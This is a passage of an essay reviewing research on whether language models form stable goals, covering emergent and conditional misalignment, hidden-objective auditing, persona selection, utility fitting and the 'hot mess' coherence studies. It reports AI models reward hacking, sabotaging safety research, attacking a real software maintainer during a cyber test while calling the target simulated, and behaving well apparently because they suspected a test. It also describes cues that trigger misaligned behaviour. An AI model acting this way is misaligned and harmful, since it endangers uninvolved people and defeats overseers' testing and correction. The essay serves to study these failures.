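Researchers can't yet trace a large language model's choices as closely as Taufeeque and colleagues traced the Sokoban network's routes, but they can train a model on one narrow task and see what else changes. This works like the devaluation test for the mouse. If the training changed a goal, the model's behaviour should change wherever that goal matters, whereas changed heuristics should affect behaviour mainly in situations that resemble the training.

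In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers then adjust the model so that it answers users helpfully and refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning is training on a smaller set of examples after pretraining, and most of the experiments here fine-tune a finished model further.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

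Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what to do about boredom. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. A longer version, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates as high as 50 per cent.

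Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code written for the same requests did not become misaligned. Models trained on identical insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, also showed no misalignment on the same questions. The spread must therefore depend on what the code implied in its context.

Neither picture easily explains the result. A heuristic such as "leave a hole in the program" has no obvious bearing on a question about boredom, so the simplest entangled picture wouldn't predict any spread. But if training had replaced a stored goal with something like "harm the user", it is hard to see why about 80 per cent of the answers stayed normal. The rate of misaligned answers also depended on the form of the question, rising from 20 to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled a coding task, as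 Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up on this effect.

### Misconduct that no example taught

The strongest evidence for something like a stored goal comes from a language model that researchers built to test auditors. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes 52 biases that the researchers invented for a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing all 52 biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited the 5 it had not been trained to exploit.

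The model was never rewarded for exploiting the 5 remaining biases. To exploit them, it had to combine something it had read with a general tendency to do what reward models score highly, as a planner would. A set of 47 unconnected habits would not have produced this behaviour. Still, the training was designed to create this objective, so the experiment shows that a language model can have one, but not that ordinary training tends to produce it. Alternatively, if the documents made these quirks seem typical of AI systems, the model might have picked them up as part of a role.

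*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic training. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, let a model learn to reward hack on coding tasks, that is, to get a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing the tasks. The model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, according to Anthropic's summary in *The persona selection model*.

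The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, based on chat-like prompts. Its misconduct disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent remained on some measures when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. The effects of safety training therefore spread much less widely than those of the earlier training, which had rewarded cheating and produced misconduct well beyond it.

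### Clean answers until a cue appears

Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same gap after applying three common remedies for emergent misalignment. One remedy mixes the bad examples with harmless ones, and another adds a round of harmless training afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, for instance by requesting it.

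Each model answered the same eight questions twice, once in plain form and once with a cue that recalled the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as Python text. For models trained on a mix of poisonous fish recipes and safe recipes without fish, the cue was a mention of fish or the sea in the question. Other language models judged the answers, and the table gives the share they judged misaligned.

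| Model and training | Plain questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three of the questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
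| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

When GPT-4o was trained only on insecure code, it misbehaved on plain questions. Replacing a tenth of that data with harmless chat almost eliminated the misbehaviour on those questions. But when the cue was present, the model misbehaved nearly as often with 20 per cent bad data as with 90 per cent. The harmless examples seem to have taught the model to behave well when the cue was absent, and had much less effect when it was present.

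This is close to what the sum of votes predicts, since its weights change with the situation. Training on harmless chat would reduce the weight of the bad behaviour in chat but leave it high around code templates. A planner with one stored harmful goal could in principle produce the same results by hiding the goal in ordinary conversation. But a planner hiding its goal from testers would have no reason to stop hiding it when someone asked for an answer in Python format.

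Adding harmless training after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers far more than mixing the two. It left a rate of only 0.41 per cent, and those answers came from two of the eight questions. In the teaching experiment, GPT-4o barely showed the effect that GPT-4.1 did, with 0.3 per cent of its answers misaligned when the teaching cue was present. The size of the effect also varied from question to question. On a question offering GPT-4o one wish, more insecure code in the training mix sometimes produced fewer misaligned answers, and repeated training runs suggest that this wasn't noise.

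The vote formula fits less well once a cue is present, because a narrow cue turned on a broad pattern of behaviour. When the models trained on insecure code saw a template, they wrote bad code, but they also gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on a wide range of topics.

### Instructions that backfire

Inoculation prompting produced the oddest cues for misalignment. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well on plain questions but became misaligned under instructions that asked for nothing bad, such as telling it to be direct and honest. The rate of misalignment reached 31 per cent across all the instructions they tried, including the training instruction. The harmless instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained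 on secure code.

Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that shared an unusual format, with answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. When asked its name in that format, the model said Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training largely prevented this. Of ten models trained this way, four never gave the name and three did so at most 1 per cent of the time. But when the instruction was also present during testing, the rate was close to 100 per cent.

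Similar instructions often worked too, and so did the opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model responding to the meaning of its instructions should not have treated a command and its negation alike, so the models seem to have responded partly to shared words. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some models called themselves Hitler 90 per cent of the time and others never did. These models differed only in the random seed used in training, so nobody could have predicted from the training data alone which would respond.

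Developers use inoculation prompting, and there are reasons to expect it to work better for them. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, Anthropic's version reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in models that learned from their own attempts at the tasks and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, using models trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculating instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time after learning from another model's answers and 11.6 per cent after learning from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4 per cent in the basic version of the experiment and 3.1 per cent when the training examples included reasoning. Both features helped, but neither removed the problem. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments did not include reinforcement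 learning, which Anthropic used.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that narrow and broad misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and that models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning. This may explain why a remedy can suppress one and leave the other. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch languages, and found that the attention heads involved overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. The trigger works through existing parts of the model, so an engineer could not simply remove it as a separate component.

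### A model told that its target was real

These experiments all created misconduct on purpose, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, came across some by accident. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI had given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. None of these actions caused real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

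In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it believed this, the fault was in its world model, and correcting the belief should have stopped the attack.

AISI tested that idea by replaying the incident in a simulation. A model working on a long task periodically continues from a summary of its work so far. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the internet connection was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue the task from there. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

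The model usually gave the right answer when asked, once it had about four of the additions, but the additions made no difference to how often it attacked when it carried on with the task. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

A simple false belief can't explain this, because the model attacked in conditions where its answers showed that it could work out the truth. A stored goal could explain it. If Mythos 5's goal gave weight to finishing the task and obeying explicit prohibitions, but little weight to avoiding harm to strangers, then a direct prohibition would usually stop it. Evidence of harm would change its answers but not its actions, because it could recognise that an act was harmful without being motivated to avoid it.

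What Mythos 5 wrote while attacking is harder to reconcile with that account. A planner that didn't care whether its target was real would have no use for the claim that it was simulated, yet Mythos 5 often made that claim and defended it badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers, and all of them pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. Honest confusion would presumably produce some errors in the other direction. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes that the current approach is acceptable.

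The entangled picture can explain the gap simply. A short question about right and wrong resembles the situations in which a model learned to give careful moral judgements, while a long technical task resembles those in which it learned to persist until it succeeded. The researchers similarly suggest that alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't check this because they lacked detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model. The replay also started when the model was already about to attack, so it measured whether new information would stop a plan under way. That may be a harder test than whether the model would have formed the plan at all.

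Mythos 5 was not the only model to behave this way. Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

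The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers think part of the improvement came from its reasoning that it might be undergoing an alignment test. If so, its good conduct may also depend on a cue.

### One scale for stated preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked a more direct question in *Utility Engineering* (2025), namely whether a language model's stated preferences fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and had each model choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a mean value μ and a variance σ² to every outcome, so that

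chance of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has a mean of 1.0 and B of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose A about 73 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted more capable models better. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer as models grew, falling below 1 per cent in the largest. The researchers concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they become more capable. Some of these values were disturbing. For instance, the fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country.

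Brown and Young had used much the same method on their maze agents, and the same caution applies, because heuristics with constant weights would also fit a common scale. Every question in a questionnaire has the same form, so most of the context stays fixed and the weights have little opportunity to vary.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent cultural values changed with how the same choice was presented. They also revisited the comparison of lives, in which Mazeika and colleagues had made the models pick one of two outcomes. When Khan and colleagues allowed a neutral answer, much of the apparent preference between countries disappeared. The order of the options matters too, because some models tend to pick whichever outcome comes first when they have no clear preference. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with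 this by asking in both orders and averaging, which turns the habit into a 50 per cent preference. That is a reasonable way to represent indifference, but it makes the answers look more consistent than they were.

Even if a model's answers fit one scale exactly, its actions might depend on something else, as Mythos 5's did when they did not match its answers.

### Training as a choice of character

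A third explanation starts from pretraining. To predict text well, a model has to predict what the people in it will say and do, including fictional characters and the AI systems of science fiction. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model therefore learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. All three work at Anthropic, and they say the idea did not originate with them.

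On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. The strongest version treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | request, character).

Suppose a model initially assigns a 98 per cent probability to the Assistant being a helpful expert, and 1 per cent each to its being a malicious character or a careless one. The expert would slip an unrequested security flaw into a program 1 per cent of the time, and each of the others would do so half the time. After one example of such code, the probability of the expert falls to 49 per cent, and that of each other character rises to 25 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have supplied it, and the probabilities would hardly change.

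This explains why the misconduct in the original experiment spread from code to unrelated questions, such as what to do about boredom. A malicious programmer is also likely to give malicious advice. The misconduct doesn't spread when the user asks for the flawed code, because writing it is then no longer evidence of bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this with the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

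Taken literally, though, the Bayesian version is too strong. Even a tiny difference in how well two characters explain the code would compound over 6,000 examples until one character had almost all the probability. But GPT-4o gave a mixture of normal and malicious answers. Marks and colleagues also think the literal version goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

There is some evidence from inside the models that narrow training can change a model's whole character. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in emergently misaligned versions and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. An engineer can thus change a great deal of a model's behaviour through one internal direction. Although this resembles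 changing a separable objective, it affects the model's manner and honesty as well as its aims, rather than replacing a goal and leaving everything else alone.

### What only the persona explanation predicts

The persona explanation predicts that the behaviours that change together will be ones that go together in people, or at least in writing about people. The separable and entangled pictures predict little about which behaviours these will be. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States had 38 states. The two answers go together only because a person from the nineteenth century would give both, since no goal connects them and the questions don't resemble each other.

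It also predicts that a model can change its behaviour just by reading about itself. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on sentences stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though the training contained no examples of it doing so. Reinforcement of earlier actions, the mechanism behind shard theory, can't explain this because there were no earlier actions to reinforce. A planner could have learned a new fact from the sentences, but would still need a reason to act on it. If reading about itself can change a model's behaviour, stories about AI in the pretraining data should matter too. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to that data made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

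Conditional misalignment is harder for the persona explanation to account for. The explanation fits the breadth of the misconduct well, since a malicious character would be malicious about everything, and Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas". But it doesn't explain why an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters should bring one out, since an author who understood the instruction would avoid them. In these experiments, heuristics that respond to surface features seem to determine which character appears, and only the behaviour that follows looks like a character's.

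The teaching experiment also shows that requesting bad behaviour during training does not always stop it from spreading. After training on insecure code requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 appeared aligned on plain questions, as the persona explanation predicts, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar teaching request.

A human-like character might behave as the model did in the AISI replay, since people often do things they would condemn if asked, and invent excuses for them. But a theory that can appeal to any human failing risks fitting every result, which was also the complaint against shard theory. Marks and colleagues sometimes protect the theory in a similar way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray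 a consistent character and failing. That may be right, but if the theory can explain inconsistency this way, few kinds of behaviour would count against it.

They say they don't know how much the theory leaves out. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own, so understanding the character is enough to predict what the system will do. At the other, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. In between, the model might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If training rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, this mechanism might switch characters whenever a user lost interest. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal.

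In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a *user* was about to toss a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would get a harmless probability puzzle, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the message, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, whereas the same model before post-training gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent. A preference that belonged only to the Assistant's character should not affect how the model predicts a user's coin toss, so post-training had apparently given the preference a wider influence. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle where a model's goals reside, however.

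The answer could also change with further training. A randomly initialised network can learn superhuman chess by reinforcement learning without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from imitating characters. More post-training gives a model more opportunity to develop goals that don't come from a character. Developers substantially increased post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona explanation becoming less useful that year. They expect it to be weakest for roles that have no character in human writing to imitate, such as running hundreds of factories directly from their sensor readings.

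## Whether more capable systems fail more consistently

An agent that competently pursues one wrong goal should fail in the same way whenever it has the opportunity. If training produces such agents, models' mistakes should become more alike as the models become more capable. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" thesis predicts roughly the opposite. Hägele and colleagues tested it by giving language models the same tasks dozens of times and measuring how much the results varied.

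### A ratio that can rise while a model improves

Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of the error's size. The table uses invented numbers to show why that matters.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Stronger | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
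| Stronger, averaging four answers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The stronger model has an eighth of the weaker one's error, and its answers vary much less. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias shrank even more than its variance did.

Averaging several answers reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini by averaging up to 32 answers to each question. An agent usually can't average several attempts because it can't undo its actions and try again.

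*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives a more extreme example, a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand. The model would score almost 1, the maximum, but it would hardly ever make a mistake. Its score is therefore no reason to think it couldn't pursue a goal its designers didn't want.

### Longer reasoning, more scattered mistakes

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. All of these date from summer 2025 or earlier, and far more capable models have since replaced them. There were four kinds of task:

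- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in science
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects, of which they used 5,700
- SWE-Bench, 500 programming tasks in which an agent repairs faults in real software
- questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected

They collected at least 30 attempts at every question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples, one set per prompt, and took three answers with each. They also prompted the leading models for a probability for each option, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty.

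Each repair's score on SWE-Bench depended on which automatic tests it passed. A test adds nothing to the error if a model's repairs always pass it, and adds only bias if they never do. If the repairs pass a test in 15 of 30 runs, that test contributes 0.25 of squared bias and 0.25 of variance.

Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions for every model and every kind of task. In an extreme case the researchers selected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every attempt.

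Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts. They found the same thing on SWE-Bench when they divided attempts by number of actions.

Another critic doubts that this removes the problem. For some questions, a short plausible argument might support only one or two answers, while a long one might support several. Suppose a model gets such a question right in 60 per cent of both its short and long attempts. Its wrong short attempts all end at B, while its wrong long attempts are evenly divided between B, C and D. Error-incoherence, calculated from squared errors, is then 0.60 for the short attempts and 0.73 for the long ones. This difference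 comes entirely from which wrong answers a long argument can reach, so the model needn't have lost track of its reasoning in the long attempts.

Some of the researchers' own results fit this objection. Questions that made one model reason longer tended to make the others reason longer too, even when the models came from different companies, so length depends partly on the question. A model that is uncertain between several answers might also reason longer and vary its answers more, without the length causing the variation.

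The best evidence on causes comes from an experiment in which the researchers directly varied how much models could reason. Larger reasoning budgets improved performance, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length by itself made models erratic, error-incoherence should have risen. So long reasoning reliably accompanies scattered mistakes, but it may be more a symptom of them than a cause.

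### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers sorted the MMLU questions into five groups by how long one large Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easier groups but higher error-incoherence on the hardest group. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group. Variance fell quickly on easy questions but slowly on hard ones, where it made up most of the remaining error.

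Two other families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave similar results on MMLU, except that Llama 3 didn't show the rise on the hardest questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

RobertM objects that the abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", even though consistency stayed the same or improved in most of the experiments on size. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the fifth, and RobertM thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. A commenter replied that the leading models have no clear order of consistency either, since Sonnet 4 was more consistent than the two OpenAI models on some tasks and less consistent on others. RobertM then softened the post's claim about how many of the experiments showed improvement.

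There seems to be no dependable trend in how consistently models fail as they become more capable, and the researchers now say much the same in their blog post. This counts against the expectation that larger models would make more uniform errors, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that smarter models become a "hot mess".

### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

Bias also fell faster than variance in a toy experiment with much smaller networks. The researchers took a bowl-shaped function of four variables and wrote a program that moves downhill in small, equal steps. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. Each transformer then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions.

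Larger networks stayed on the correct path for longer. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. If that were true of AI systems in general, it would be the opposite of the usual worry, which is that systems will become capable without learning the intended goal.

RobertM replies that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different objective. A commenter who defends the paper still counts the result as evidence that networks learn the right target first, but thinks it is an open question how strong that evidence is.

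This evidence about goal misgeneralization looks weak because every path in the training data led to the true lowest point, so the networks had no proxy to learn. A test of goal misgeneralization would need two functions whose downhill paths agree throughout training and diverge afterwards.

The networks' variance is also a different quantity from the language models' variance, which came from repeated attempts. The networks always chose their most probable output, so the same starting position always produced the same path. Their variance must therefore come from differences between starting positions.

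### Fifteen people rank sixty things

The paper also reprints the survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay. Four people each listed one type of entity: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five others ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. In all three groupings (animals and humans, AI models, organisations), entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

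The survey records opinions, and it is not obvious what respondents were judging. To assess coherence, they had to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A person with many complicated aims would do badly on the first criterion but might do well on the last.

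Readers of the 2023 essay suggested several reasons why simple things might seem coherent. An oak tree's behaviour is easy to describe, but the tree won't pull a lever to get water when it is dry. A rat might learn to do so, though its behaviour is harder to describe. Intelligent things also act in more kinds of situations, so an observer sees more varied behaviour and may attribute this to a lack of purpose.

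For organisations, how people made the list could produce the pattern by itself. People think of well-known organisations, and an organisation can become well known by being clever or by being well coordinated. One that is neither tends to stay obscure. Among well-known organisations, cleverness and coordination will then seem to trade off even if they are unrelated in general.

### What the researchers revised

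The researcher who conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" was the better name also mentioned two kinds of coherence that the study hadn't measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another.

The revised paper and blog post replace "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" or "incoherence in errors" in most places. The blog post used to claim that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence", and now claims only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. It calls the result on long tasks the most robust finding and adds a paragraph on the limits of the method.

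The abstract still stresses the settings in which larger models were more incoherent and suggests a future with industrial accidents and less consistent pursuit of wrong goals. The paper also still argues that systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that a randomly chosen system would almost never be one. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Training is a directed search, so a property's rarity among random systems is weak evidence about whether training will produce it.

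### Why the ratio can't choose between the two pictures

A defender of the paper argued that variance does matter here. If skill generalizes further than the intended goal, a capable system with a wrong goal can find the best way to reach it and would probably act much the same way each time. The agent that runs past the coin is an example. Ordinary mistakes may depend on chance or on irrelevant details, so they would vary more. High variance and low bias would then be some evidence against the separable picture's worst case.

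That is reasonable, but good strategies sometimes require variety. For example, anyone who always plays the same move in rock-paper-scissors will lose to an opponent who notices. RobertM points out that a system hiding a goal could also look friendly and slightly erratic while someone was measuring it.

More importantly, none of these tasks involves the relevant kind of distribution shift. GPQA has right answers, and training rewards models for giving them. Nothing in the experiments stood in for the right answer as the corner stood in for the cheese in the maze, so the models had little opportunity to pursue a learned proxy.

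Hägele and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They divide bias into two parts, the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between the training objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but they expect it to dominate when designers specify the objective badly, because greater capability should shrink the other sources of error. A misgeneralized goal could also come to dominate the error, even if the designers specified the objective well.

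Heuristics don't have to produce variance. A habit-driven mouse that always takes the action with the most votes makes the same mistakes every time it runs the same maze, as a planner with a wrong goal would. The changing examples in the GPQA and MMLU prompts might have exposed a few rules that depend on context. But on SWE-Bench and the questions about attitudes, the researchers repeated the same prompt, so a deterministic bundle of heuristics would have shown no variance.

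### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to testing consistency across contexts, though the contexts differ only slightly. It tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

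The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8 per cent of families. All five scored 100 per cent on a lenient measure that gives credit for succeeding at least once in four tries, so their failures were seldom due to a lack of ability.

Passing a family seems to require 16 correct answers, four to each of four questions. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are random, it should pass about 61 per cent of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in particular families. A model can therefore be erratic on any one question while being fairly predictable in which families it fails. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did on text.

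Twelve of the models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored at least 98.5 per cent on the lenient measure, which reflects what a model can do at its best. Their scores on the strict measure, which reflects how dependably a model does it, ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent.

These figures exaggerate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that models answer unreliably. They built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam also doesn't measure goals, since a model that miscounts mugs in one picture but not in the next has unreliable perception, whatever its goals.

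### Long tasks reward consistency

Rojas notes that small error rates compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and never corrects itself would fail more than half of 23-step tasks. Agents now succeed at much longer tasks, so they must be correcting many of their mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues mention two recent cases from mathematics. One is AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The other is a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

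Hägele and colleagues had warned that variance builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. In formal mathematics, the proof checker corrects some of it by rejecting any invalid step. These successes are therefore weaker evidence about tasks such as running a business, where nobody may notice a bad decision for months.

One commenter on RobertM's post argues that developers will get consistency anyway, because they want systems that can solve new problems. Solving a new problem takes a long chain of inferences, and a system that loses track of its purpose partway through won't finish it. Others argue that users and training both favour systems that get things done, so a brilliant system that keeps undermining itself will lose out to a slightly less brilliant but better organised one.

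This is a good argument for expecting competence within a task, but not for expecting the same goal across tasks. People choose which problem a model works on, and copies of the same model can work just as steadily on something unrelated the next day. A general planner that accepts one assignment after another would do well on every long task without having a permanent goal.

### Reflection might merge goals

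Another argument is that a capable agent would unify its goals by thinking about them. For example, a person camping in a forest might at first become alert purely out of habit on hearing a crunching noise at night. On reflection, the person realizes that this alertness helps to avoid being ambushed by a predator, and can then pursue that aim directly, for instance by not camping beside a waterfall that would drown out the noise. Further reflection might show that avoiding ambushes, escaping from fights and several other aims all serve the broader aim of staying alive.

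Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Each step makes the agent more adaptable, because it can still follow a broad aim where its old habits don't apply. If the process repeats often enough, the agent might end up with a single overall goal.

If this is right, an agent could fit the entangled picture early in its development and the separable picture later. The merged goal might also be one that nobody expected. An agent that has decided what its habits were for may overrule a habit that no longer seems to serve that purpose, and that habit may have been the part its designers cared about.

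Some aims may not merge, however. An agent that likes both diamonds and ice cream may find no deeper aim behind the two and can only decide how much of one it would give up for the other, though that would still make its choices consistent. But the argument mostly describes what reflection could do, and experiments on language models give it little support so far. Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm a real person and then carry on attacking, so being able to reach a judgement didn't make it act on that judgement.

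### Skill without one overall project

People are the most obvious counterexample. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* observes that people get better at whatever they take up without their projects having to contribute more and more to a single one. Someone can take up acrobatics without connecting it to the rest of their life. A baby has only a handful of possible actions and directs nearly all of them at being fed or getting to sleep. An adult is far more capable, but much harder to describe as working towards one goal.

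The same commenter thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. The commenter suggests distinguishing relative from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts, compared with what small rearrangements of those parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all.

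A ten-person company where everyone knows what everyone else is doing has high relative coherence. A company with 100,000 employees may have teams that duplicate or obstruct each other's work, but it may still coordinate more people on one product than the small company could hire. The larger company has lower relative coherence but much higher absolute coherence.

This explains much of the disagreement. People who point out that systems can complete longer and longer tasks have evidence that absolute coherence is rising, which is close to saying that the systems are more capable. The survey respondents were probably judging something closer to relative coherence. Neither kind of coherence is the same as having one goal. An agent with fifty unrelated aims could have high relative coherence if it made sensible trade-offs between them and wasted nothing.

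Becoming more unified also takes time and effort, which are limited. An agent may get more of what it wants by acting with its somewhat disorganised mind than by organising it first. Another commenter sees an exception for agents whose goals have no upper limit, because the more such an agent could eventually gain, the more it benefits from getting organised at the start. Unity would then depend on an agent's particular goals as much as on its capability.

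Greater capability probably makes systems better at completing tasks they start, and perhaps less likely to undermine themselves. The argument that it also gives them one stable goal depends on reflection and self-modification producing that goal, which nobody has yet shown in a trained model.

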